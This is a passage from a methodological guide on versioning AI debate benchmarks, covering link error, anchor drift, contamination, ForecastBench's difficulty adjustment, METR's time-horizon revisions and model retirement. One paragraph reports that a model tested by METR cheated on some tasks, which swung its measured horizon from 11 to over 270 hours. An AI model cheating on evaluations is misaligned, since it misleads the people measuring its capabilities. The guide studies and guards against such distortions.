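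The formula that OECD used for PISA from 2006 to 2012 is slightly more complicated, because several PISA questions often share one text and some are worth more points than others. With one question per text and equal points, it becomes

√( Σ(c_j − c̄)² / (K(K − 1)) )

where c_j is the shift of question j, c̄ is the average shift and K is the number of questions. This is the standard deviation divided by √K, the same as the formula above. PISA has calculated link error differently since 2015, and *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA* (2024) finds that the new method captures different kinds of uncertainty rather than generalising the old one.

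PISA's grouping of questions matters for debate too, because three motions on trade policy may all become easier for the same reason and then provide little more information than one. If the 90 anchors consist of 30 such groups whose motions change difficulty together, the link error is 12/√30 = 2.2 points instead of 1.3.

Link error matters only in comparisons across versions. If the link makes every version 2 score 2 points too high, the ranking of models within version 2 stays the same. OECD illustrates the other case with Norway, whose average mathematics score was 495 in 2003 and 498 in 2009. The standard errors of the two averages were 2.38 and 2.40, and the link error was 1.99:

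√(2.38² + 2.40² + 1.99²) = 3.92

The 3-point rise is less than one standard error. Testing more Norwegian students would have reduced the first two terms but not the third.

This sum doesn't carry over exactly to a debate suite. PISA estimates the difficulty of each question from thousands of students, so the shifts contain little noise. In a debate suite, each shift may come from only a few speeches, and the standard deviation of 12 already includes much of the randomness in their scores. An operator who added a separate error for the same speeches would count that randomness twice.

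Large educational tests keep many anchors. According to *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS*, the international tests TIMSS (mathematics and science) and PIRLS (reading) each share 60% of their questions with the next edition. The eighth-grade TIMSS tests of 2007 and 2011 shared 126 mathematics questions and 125 science questions. Keeping 60% of a 120-motion suite would give 72 anchors and, in the example, a link error of 1.4 points.

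The judge also has to stay the same, or the change of judge will affect the anchor scores. If the judge must change, the new one can rescore the stored version 1 speeches, so that the same judge scores both versions without new debates.

### Finding anchors that have drifted

An anchor stops being useful if something other than the debaters' skill changes its difficulty. For example, a new law might settle half the argument. PISA's staff look for similar problems by plotting each question's difficulty in one country against its difficulty internationally. Most points lie near a diagonal line. In OECD's example, the staff list every question more than 0.65 logits from its expected place and ask the country to check it for translation or printing errors.

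For a debate suite, the two axes would be a motion's average score on version 1 and on version 2. A reasonable rule is to examine any anchor whose shift differs from the typical shift by more than three standard deviations, or 36 points in the example. If the shifts follow a bell curve, this rule will flag a sound anchor in about one of every four updates for a suite with 90 sound anchors. A limit of two standard deviations would flag about four sound anchors per update.

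Suppose all but one of the anchors rise by 6 points on average, and the last one falls by 40. That one anchor lowers the estimated improvement from 6 points to 5.5 if there are 90 anchors, and to 1.4 if there are 10.

The operator should drop a flagged anchor only after finding a cause unrelated to debating skill. Dropping every unusual motion automatically makes the remaining shifts look more alike than they are, so the link error comes out too small. If there is no clear cause, the operator can report the result with and without the motion.

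### When the anchors are exposed

This check can't detect a change that affects all the anchors equally, and exposure may cause one. Suppose the newer models really are 6 points better, and training on version 1's motions and transcripts adds another 4 points on every anchor. The average shift is then 10 points. No anchor stands out and the link error is as small as before, so the operator reports 10 points of progress with a narrow margin of error.

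The mistake also affects scores on the new motions. The newer models have not been exposed to these motions, so they score 4 points lower on them than on the anchors. An operator who trusts the anchors will conclude that the new motions are 4 points harder and adjust the scores upwards. This treats the effect of exposure as a difference in difficulty, which makes the error easy to miss.

An unexposed bridge model can reveal the error. If it scores the same on the anchors as on the new motions, the new motions are probably no harder, at least for that model, and the newer models' 4-point drop is more likely due to exposure. This is the second section's comparison of old and new motions, with the bridge model replacing the older model.

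Private anchors protect better, but few suites have enough of them. When the anchors are public, an operator should treat the anchor-based estimate of progress as probably too high, and trust it least when a bridge-based estimate is much lower.

### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has had to connect results from changing question sets on a large scale. Its organisers draw a new set every two weeks from a growing bank of questions about future events. Forecasters give each event a probability. Their Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

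*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) found that, on ForecastBench questions, the choice of question accounted for 77% of the variation in Brier scores and the choice of model for 3.2%. The second figure is imprecise because the main analysis had only seven models. Still, a model that happened to get easy questions could well score better than a stronger model.

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, announced a difficulty-adjusted score. For questions generated from public data, such as economic statistics, they use a two-way fixed effects model. In its standard form, the equation is

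b_ij = f_i + q_j + e_ij

Here b_ij is the Brier score of forecaster i on question j, f_i is the forecaster's general level of error, q_j is the question's difficulty and e_ij is everything else. A program estimates all the f and q values together. Subtracting q_j from each score gives an estimate of the forecaster's skill that accounts for the difficulty of the questions it answered.

Two forecasters that share no questions can be compared through a third that answered both sets. In an invented example where lower scores are better, forecaster A averages 0.10 on the 2024 questions and forecaster B averages 0.10 on the 2025 questions. The third forecaster averages 0.15 in 2024 and 0.12 in 2025. If the third forecaster's ability didn't change, the 2025 questions were 0.03 easier. B would therefore have averaged about 0.13 on the 2024 questions, which makes A the better forecaster.

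The comparison that attracted the most attention was between superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, and the best language model, GPT-4.5. In the October 2025 results, superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101. The superforecasters had answered their questions in July 2024, and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so the two shared no questions. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison relies entirely on intermediate models to link the two.

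For questions taken from prediction markets, the adjustment instead uses the market's own Brier score to measure difficulty. The market has a forecast for every such question, so its score can always be used to connect results from different versions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the comparison is partly an extrapolation rather than a contest on the same questions. It also argues that developers now know the types of data question and where the answers come from, so they can prepare for questions that were new to the superforecasters in 2024.

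The dispute intensified in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing improving AI models with two-year-old data on human forecasters, and that the statistical link between the two gets less reliable every month. The institute had listed the same weakness among its caveats.

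The extrapolation is serious mainly if the adjustment treats hard and easy questions unfairly. Dominus (2026) tested this in *The Copier Line* on 423,396 forecasts of market questions and found that the adjustment isn't quite fair. When the market's error was higher on one question than on another, the average forecaster's error was higher by only about two-thirds as much. Someone who drew many hard questions would therefore get too good an adjusted score.

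Correcting for the superforecasters' particular mix of market questions changed their score by only 0.0006, while their lead over the market was 0.0173. Dominus also reports a simulation by the institute in which rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, against 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores. The adjustment is clearly better than none, and Good Judgment's first objection seems to matter little in practice for market questions. Dominus's test doesn't cover the data questions, where the link does depend on other models.

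Good Judgment's objection about preparation is harder to answer. If developers have tuned their newer models to the types of data question in ForecastBench, those models will do better on these questions without being better forecasters in general. The fixed effects equation can't separate the effects of this tuning from a general improvement in forecasting, for the same reason that exposed anchors can't.

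ForecastBench also shows that a published score can move when nothing about the forecaster has changed. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has used the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

The organisers calculate the index by adding the average difficulty of all the questions back to the adjusted score, then taking a square root. According to Dominus, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the pool of questions had become harder on average, although their forecasts and adjusted score were the same. Because of the square root, their lead over the market's own forecasts also shrank, from 4.0 index points to 3.3. A new baseline for Bradley–Terry ratings would not have changed that gap.

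The choice of scale also affects trend lines. When the organisers switched to the index, the ranking stayed the same, but the straight-line forecast of when models would match superforecasters moved from March to May 2027. A straight line on one scale is a curve on the other, and Kučinskas and colleagues had no strong evidence about which scale gives the straighter trend. The institute announced likely parity only four months later, in July 2026.

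The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would let people and current models answer the same questions.

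## Reporting overlap and changes between versions

When a suite changes, a change in results may come from the models, the motions, the judge or the calculation. Readers can tell these causes apart only if the operator publishes a release note with every version.

### What a release note should contain

The note should list every motion with a permanent identifier and the dates the operator recorded when admitting it. A retired motion's identifier should never go to another motion. A reworded motion keeps its number but gets a new letter, so 017a becomes 017b.

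The letter in 017b marks it as a rewording of 017a. Readers should treat it as a new motion when comparing scores, since the new wording may be easier or harder to argue, but they should use 017a's date when judging exposure. For private motions, the operator can publish the identifiers, dates and themes without the wording.

Next come the counts and the results. In the running example, suppose the developer has withdrawn the older model, so its only results are those from version 1. The note for version 2 might then contain:

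| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Motions | 90 kept, 0 reworded, 30 removed, 30 added |
| Results on the 90 shared motions, against the bridge model | Older model won 87 of 180 (48%); newer model won 108 of 180 (60%) |
| Results on the 30 removed motions | Older model won 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Results on the 30 new motions | Newer model won 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Earlier models re-run | Bridge model |
| Earlier models not re-run | Older model, withdrawn by its developer |
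| Other changes | None to the judge, prompts or analysis |

Across all motions, the newer model does 53 rating points better against the bridge model than the older one did. On the shared motions alone, it does 82 points better. The estimates differ because the older model did relatively well on the motions that were removed, and the newer model did relatively badly on their replacements. The 95% margins are about ±63 and ±73 points, so the two estimates are compatible. But a reader who saw only the 53-point estimate would not know how much it depends on the choice of motions.

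The 82 points come from motions that both models debated, but exposure to those motions may have inflated the figure. The new motions avoid that problem but can't be used to compare the two models, because the older one never debated them. The note therefore needs both sets of results.

The list of models not re-run should give a reason for each one, because a selective re-run can mislead. If an operator re-runs only the models that did best on version 1, some of them were probably lucky the first time, so their results will tend to fall on version 2 even if the test is no less favourable to them.

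### Measuring overlap

"75% overlap" can mean several things. If version 1 has N₁ motions, version 2 has N₂, and K motions appear word for word in both, two common measures are:

share of the old version kept = K / N₁

share of all distinct motions in common = K / (N₁ + N₂ − K)

In the example, the operator kept 90 of 120 motions, or 75%. Together, the two versions contain 150 distinct motions and share 90 of them, or 60%. The second percentage is lower because its total includes both the 30 dropped motions and their 30 replacements.

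The measures differ more when a suite grows. If the operator keeps all 120 motions and adds another 120, the share kept is 100%, which could be misread as no change, while the share of distinct motions in common is 50%.

Both measures count every motion equally, even if the operator ran many more debates on some than on others. A third measure corrects for this:

overlap by debates = version 2 debates on shared motions / all version 2 debates

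Suppose the operator wants precise results on the new motions, so runs 50 debates on each but only 10 on each shared motion. That makes 1,500 debates on new motions and 900 on shared ones. The overlap by debates is 900/2,400, or 37.5%, even though three-quarters of the motions are shared. If models debate different selections of motions, the operator should calculate this figure for each model.

The note should also give K, the number of shared motions, because link error depends mainly on that number. A set of 90 shared motions links two versions about equally well whether the suite has 120 motions or 900.

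Reporting only the overlap with the previous version is also not enough. The next table shows how many motions versions share when a suite always has 120 motions and the operator replaces the oldest 30 at each update.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 120 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Version 2 | 90 | 120 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Version 3 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 90 | 60 |
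| Version 4 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 90 |
| Version 5 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |

Versions 1 and 5 have no motions in common, even though every release note could accurately give the carryover from the previous version as 75%. The number of motions shared with version 1, as a percentage of all distinct motions in the two versions compared, falls even faster, from 60% for version 2 to 33%, 14% and then zero for version 5. Each release note should therefore add a row to a table like this one, comparing the new version with all earlier ones.

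### Numbering the versions

A version number can warn readers about a change before they open the release note. One workable scheme uses three numbers, such as 1.2.1:

- The last number changes for a correction, which leaves everything that the debaters and the judge read exactly as it was. Fixing a wrong date in a motion's record is an example.
- The middle number changes when the operator adds, removes or rewords any motion. Even a spelling correction counts, because otherwise someone has to decide which edits are harmless. The operator can save small edits for the next planned update.
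- The first number changes when direct comparability ends and a new series begins. This happens when fewer than half of the series' original motions remain unchanged, or when the operator changes the planned mix of subjects.

The one-half threshold is a convention rather than a statistical boundary, meant to stop a series from drifting indefinitely through small updates. Under these rules, the five versions in the table would be numbered 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1. A chart should break its trend line between 1.2 and 2.0, and anyone comparing models across the break should show the bridge or anchor calculation with its margin of error.

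The judge, the prompts and the analysis code need numbers of their own, because changing one of them has different consequences from changing the motions:

| What changes | What the operator can reuse | What the operator must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis code | Debates and verdicts | Ratings |
| Judge | Debates | Verdicts and ratings |
| Prompts or debate rules | Motions | Debates, verdicts and ratings |
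| Some motions | Debates and verdicts on the unchanged motions | Debates and verdicts on the other motions, and all ratings |

The second row has an exception for designs, including Cao and Zhao's, in which the judge can ask for another round. A new judge might have stopped those debates earlier or let them run longer, so its verdicts on the stored transcripts would not show what it would have done.

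A full label might read "motions 1.1, judge 2, prompts 1, analysis 3". A result also needs the exact version and settings of each debater and of any model used as a judge, because a product name may cover several models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5 as a system in which a router sends each request either to a fast model or to one that reasons for longer. GPT-5.4 lets users choose its level of reasoning effort, so two operators could both report results for "GPT-5.4" after testing it at different levels.

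### How METR reported a new version of its test

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides an example from outside debate of a careful, informative release note. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which updated both the test and the resulting estimates.

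METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also edited 53 tasks. Of these, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new estimate of how long people need to complete them, and 13 got both. Most of the removed and edited tasks had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or were easy to pass by cheating.

The announcement does not give the number of unchanged tasks, but readers can calculate it from the other counts. Removing 15 of the original 170 tasks leaves 155, and adding 73 gives 228, which matches the reported total. METR describes 53 tasks as "updated", which implies that they were among the 155 already in the suite. That leaves 155 − 53 = 102 unchanged tasks.

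The overlap then depends heavily on how one treats the edits:

| | Edited tasks count as the same | Edited tasks count as different |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the old version kept | 155 of 170 (91%) | 102 of 170 (60%) |
| Share of all distinct tasks in common | 155 of 243 (64%) | 102 of 296 (34%) |

The stricter count is safer, but it slightly understates what METR could reuse. For the 13 tasks where only the time estimate changed, the models' earlier attempts remained valid, and METR just had to recalculate the horizons. The equivalent in a debate suite is changing the analysis code while keeping the same debates and verdicts.

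METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had results on the old version. It left out the others because some were no longer available, some (such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some had been far from the best when they came out. It did not say which reason applied to each of the remaining 16 models. A debate release note should give the reason for each model it leaves out.

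The estimates moved in different directions for older and newer models:

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of GPT-4 1106 on the old version and 59 times as long on the new one. For models released since 2023, the doubling time of the leading horizon fell from 165 days to 131. METR described this as 20% faster progress, which is roughly the percentage fall in the doubling time. The change looks larger as annual growth, which rose from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

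The change in tasks explains only part of the difference between the two trends. METR had not re-run every model, so it fitted the trends to overlapping but different sets of models. Refitting the old trend to only the re-run models would have removed that mismatch.

The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days on the old version and 197 on the new one. This is weak evidence of stability because both trends use the old estimates for models from before 2023, which METR disclosed it had not re-run. A debate operator who combines old and new ratings in one chart should likewise mark every model that has not debated the new motions.

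METR also warned against dismissing such a change just because the new doubling time of 131 days lies within the old estimate's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but these two versions share many of their tasks. Much of the chance variation is therefore common to both and should cancel out when they are compared. To test a difference between two suite versions, an operator should resample shared motions together in both versions and calculate the difference each time.

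### Separating a change of software from a change of tasks

METR had changed two things at once. Besides revising the tasks, it moved from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effects, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs, and three models on the new tasks with both. OpenAI's o3 was in both comparisons:

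| o3's time horizon | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

Changing the software from Vivaria to Inspect lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Changing the tasks raised it by 23% under Vivaria and by 53% under Inspect. The size of each effect depends on which change comes first, so a note that gave only one of the four comparisons could overstate or understate the importance of the new tasks.

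METR concluded that most of the changes came from the tasks and from random variation between runs, and relatively little from the software. The results on the new tasks support this, since no model's horizon differed by more than 3 minutes between Vivaria and Inspect. The evidence from the old tasks is more mixed, because GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 under Inspect.

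A debate operator who changes the judge and the motions together can fill in the four combinations of a similar table with only two sets of debates, because both judges can read the same transcripts. Separating a change of prompts from a change of motions takes more debates, because each combination needs its own set.

METR thought the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and attributed this to updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. It concluded that it needed to define the population of tasks on which it wants to measure performance. For a debate suite, the specification of themes and question types defines the population of motions. The release note should show how many kept, removed and added motions fall into each category, so readers can see whether the mix has shifted.

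A suite can also grow while the quality of some of its data gets worse. METR more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty for the strongest models. For example, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 went from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of the original 14. The debate equivalent is a larger set of motions with fewer pilot debates on each.

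The announcement omits an important result, the horizons for the 102 unchanged tasks alone. Without them, readers cannot see directly how much of GPT-5's 55% rise came from new tasks and how much from edits and removals, but they can calculate this from the data METR published on both versions.

### When only the analysis changes

Five weeks after the release, METR's estimates changed again, although the tasks and the models' attempts stayed the same. In a March 2026 note, METR explained the statistical model behind the estimates:

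P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and the slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles the Bradley–Terry formula, with the task in place of the opponent.

The analysis code mistakenly included a penalty on large values of β. The penalty made the fitted curves too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0.

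METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the public page for these results, lists dated updates, including the 3 March correction, and keeps results from the two task suites in separate series. But METR kept the name Time Horizon 1.1 after the correction, so a reader who finds the two Claude Opus 4.6 figures in different articles cannot tell from the version name why they differ. The reader could have seen why immediately if the analysis code had its own version number.

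The March note also tests other reasonable analysis choices. Using different curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. If METR had counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Removing the unexpected failures on easy tasks allows a much steeper curve, which crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Better results can therefore produce a worse score, and readers can discover this only if the operator publishes the analysis method and the results behind the score.

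The scoring rules can matter even more than the curve. Metavert reports that when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A debate operator must likewise decide how to count refusals and unfinished debates, and should treat any change in that rule as a new version of the analysis.

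METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often amounting to a factor of two in either direction. In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task. An error common to all the tasks could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. This suggests why the trend can be steadier than the individual estimates, since an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount cancels out when one compares models. Changing the tasks moved the horizons of older and newer models in opposite directions, so that effect did not cancel.

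Even when the tasks stay the same, equal steps on the published scale may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

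A breakdown by type of task can reveal other problems that a total hides. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR suspects that this drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect an estimate. The drop came mainly from a few tasks about improving the performance of machine-learning code, a kind of work at which the model seems especially strong. Exposure to the public tasks could also cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks responsible. A debate suite with public and private motions should report the same breakdown, with the number of motions in each group.

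Finally, a release note should state the range in which the results are reliable, and the operator should update that range as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that few of its tasks were still too hard for the best models. In May, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities as getting harder to measure. A debate suite reaches a similar limit when a new model wins almost every debate. The model's rating then depends on a few losses, so the operator should report that it is far ahead rather than give a precise lead.

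## Keeping old results reproducible and counting the cost

A reader who doubts an old rating can recalculate it from the stored verdicts, have a judge read the stored transcripts again, or run the debates again. Only the first two checks can rely entirely on an operator's archive.

A reader can recalculate the ratings from a log with one line per debate, giving the motion's identifier, the model on each side, the speaking order, the judge, the verdict and the date. The reader also needs the analysis code and the rule for counting refusals. A full round robin of 12 models on 120 motions takes only 15,840 lines, and the ratings can be recalculated even if none of the models is still available.

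Judging a debate again requires the full transcript exactly as the original judge received it, along with any evidence pack and the judge's instructions. If that judge no longer exists, another can replace it.

To rerun the debates, the reader needs the same debaters, prompts, settings and search tools. Even then the speeches will differ, because models choose their words partly at random. A rerun can confirm a win rate only within its margin of error. If two equally strong models debate 240 times in each of two runs, a model's win rate will differ between the runs by nine percentage points or more about one time in twenty.

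Old settings can also disappear. Many evaluators fix the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed this setting from the October 2026 version of its API, the interface other programs use to access its models. Google deprecated the same setting in July 2026.

The suite's policy on motions affects who can make each check:

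| Policy | Recalculate ratings | Judge transcripts again | Run debates again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public frozen suite | Anyone | Anyone, if the operator publishes the transcripts | Anyone, while the models last |
| Partial replacement | Anyone, version by version | As above | As above, if the operator keeps the lists of dropped motions |
| Growing bank | Anyone with the dated snapshot behind the rating | As above | As above, if the operator stored which models met on which motion |
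| New set for each edition | Anyone, within one edition | As above | As above, once the organisers publish the motions |
| Private frozen suite | Anyone, if the operator publishes verdicts without the wording | The operator and approved auditors | The operator only |

### When developers withdraw models

A withdrawn model can't repeat its old debates or debate new motions. If it was meant to be a bridge to the next version, the operator has to run its debates on the new motions before its retirement date.

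Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in the model's full name, 5 August 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months by the same measure. Models like these would be available for only one or two updates of a suite that is updated yearly.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. GPT-5 and o3 got six months' notice of their shutdown on 11 December 2026. But on 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, only three months later. An operator should therefore plan around the date listed for each model rather than the general policy.

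Google creates a different risk because it often redirects requests for a retired Gemini API model to a newer one. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began routing requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash eight weeks later. In September it said it would keep serving the Gemini 2.5 models until further notice. But Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, shows that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December.

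A rerouted request is harder to notice than a failed one because it produces a normal-looking debate by the wrong model. An operator who used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a bridge in November and again in mid-December would have connected two versions of the suite through two different models. The operator might then take the second model's results as a sign that the bridge had become stronger or that the new motions suited it.

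The operator should check the developer's release notes on the day of every run and avoid names such as "gemini-flash-latest", which Google switched to a different model in both January and May 2026. Retirement can also work differently across platforms. On Google Cloud, a request for a retired model typically returns an error instead of going to a replacement. Anthropic notes that Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so a model may stay available longer there.

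Within two years, model retirements can make a study impossible to rerun. The 2025 tournament on whether models argue better for their own beliefs used four models as debaters and one as the judge. By mid-January 2027, their developers will have removed all five from their standard services.

Four of the six strongest reference models that Cao and Zhao intend new models to debate (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) will also be unavailable by the same date, and GPT-4o is their main judge as well. Their stored debates will still be usable, but a strong new model will have few suitable opponents. METR had a similar difficulty and could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some had been withdrawn.

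The best preparation for a model's retirement is a reserve of motions that have already passed the pilot. When a retirement notice arrives, the operator can have the departing model debate three bridge models on 30 reserve motions, which takes 180 debates with side swaps. Later models can debate the same bridge models on the same motions. Sixty days is enough for these debates but may not be enough to write and pilot the motions too.

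### Preserved weights and open-weight bridges

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz called this and the accompanying measures better than anything he had seen at other AI labs.

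Keeping a model's weights means it can be restored later, but an outside operator still can't use it now. Anthropic says the cost of public access grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Its one exception is Claude Opus 3, which retired in January 2026 but remains available to paying subscribers, and on the API by request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models. OpenAI says developers may sometimes be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown.

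An open-weight model, which anyone can download, avoids this dependence. Once the operator has a copy, no developer can withdraw it, reroute it or remove its settings. Its training data doesn't change either, so a model from 2024 could still debate in 2030 without having been trained on motions written in 2026. The operator can also run it on private motions without sending them to another company.

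Open-weight bridges can be strong. DeepSeek V3, which has open weights, won the most debates of the eleven models in Cao and Zhao's tournament. The operator will still have to add a stronger bridge as models improve, but can run the overlapping debates at any time if both bridges have open weights.

The main drawback is the hardware. Llama 3.1 405B, the model in *This House Debates AI*, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes of memory before the model has processed any text. Operators often compress weights to save memory, which can slightly change a model's output. The archive should therefore include the exact files, the compression level and the version of the software that runs the model.

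A reasonable set of three bridges is two open-weight models from different developers and one leading commercial model. The commercial model is a closer match for new contestants, while the open-weight models can still link old and new results after the commercial model is retired.

### Replacing the judge

Judges get retired too, and an operator may want to replace one that makes too many mistakes. Suppose one model leads another by 100 rating points on version 1 of the suite under the old judge, and by 60 on version 2 under a new judge. The 40-point fall could come from the judge, the motions or both, and running more debates under the same arrangement won't identify the cause.

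The simplest solution is to change the motions and the judge one at a time. If that isn't possible, the new judge can score version 1's transcripts. Suppose the lead fell from 100 points in version 1 to 60 in version 2, and the new judge puts the version 1 lead at 70. The change of judge then accounts for 30 points of the fall, and the remaining 10 come from the new motions or chance.

This works even after the old judge has retired, because its verdicts on version 1 are already in the archive. To check whether the two judges also differ by 30 points on the new motions, the operator needs the old judge's verdicts on some version 2 debates, and can collect them only before that judge retires.

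Cao and Zhao's seven-judge test shows how much a judge can change. Six of the judges put the four debaters in the same order, but the gaps between the models were much less consistent. The final column of the table comes from fitting Bradley–Terry ratings to each judge's win totals:

| Judge | Mistral Large's wins out of 300 | Mistral 7B's wins out of 300 | Approximate rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
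| GPT-4o mini | 233 | 61 | 370 |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 68 | 300 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 202 | 81 | 235 |
| Mistral Large | 209 | 93 | 220 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 169 | 117 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 167 | 127 | 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 150 | 149 | 2 |

If an operator had replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.1 8B between versions, Mistral Large's lead would have shrunk by about four-fifths, and a reader might have concluded that the weaker model was catching up fast.

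Four of the judges were also contestants, but the totals show no obvious favouritism. GPT-4o mini won 192 debates with itself as judge and 191 with GPT-4o as judge. Mistral Large won slightly fewer with itself as judge than with GPT-4o.

Mistral 7B's result came from a technical failure. It often didn't give its verdict in the required format, and the software then awarded the debate to the side defending the official answer. Since each model defended that answer in half its debates, all four won about half. An archive should therefore keep the judge's raw output as well as the verdict. An operator who sees every model's win rate move towards 50% after a change of judge should look for default verdicts first.

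Cao and Zhao conclude that the ranking is fairly robust as long as the judge can follow instructions. That conclusion is reasonable for these four models, but it doesn't establish that judges would agree about closely matched models. With the original Llama 3.1 8B as judge, Mistral Large finished only five wins ahead of GPT-4o mini. The questions also had official answers, which left less room for a judge's own opinions than a contested motion would.

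Each judge had its own tournament, so the debates differed too. Part of the variation in the table comes from chance, though chance alone could hardly explain the difference between a gap of 70 points and one of 370. Having every judge read the same transcripts would have measured the differences more precisely and required only one set of debates.

An operator can then count the debates on which the old and new judges disagree. Suppose both read 400 debates between models from developer A and models from developer B, and they disagree on 60. The new judge switches the win to A's model in 40 of these and to B's in 20. If neither developer's models benefited from the change, an imbalance this large would occur only about 1% of the time. The new judge probably favours A's models more than the old one did, but this doesn't show which judge is right.

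### Checking a judge against people

To compare both judges with human scorers, the operator has each judge score the 631 human-scored speeches described in the first section. The operator then checks whether the judges rank the speeches as people did and whether their averages are similar.

Suppose the old judge scores speeches 0.4 points below the human average, and the new judge scores them 1.1 points below. If average scores on the suite fall by about 0.7 at the next update, the new judge is the most likely cause.

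A judge's good result on these speeches is limited evidence that it will work well on a newer suite. They are single speeches, so they don't test whether the judge can detect when a debater fails to answer an opponent. They date from 2021 or earlier, so a new judge may have trained on them and perhaps on the human ratings. They also cover 76 old topics, and a judge that agrees with people on those may still be biased on a motion written this year.

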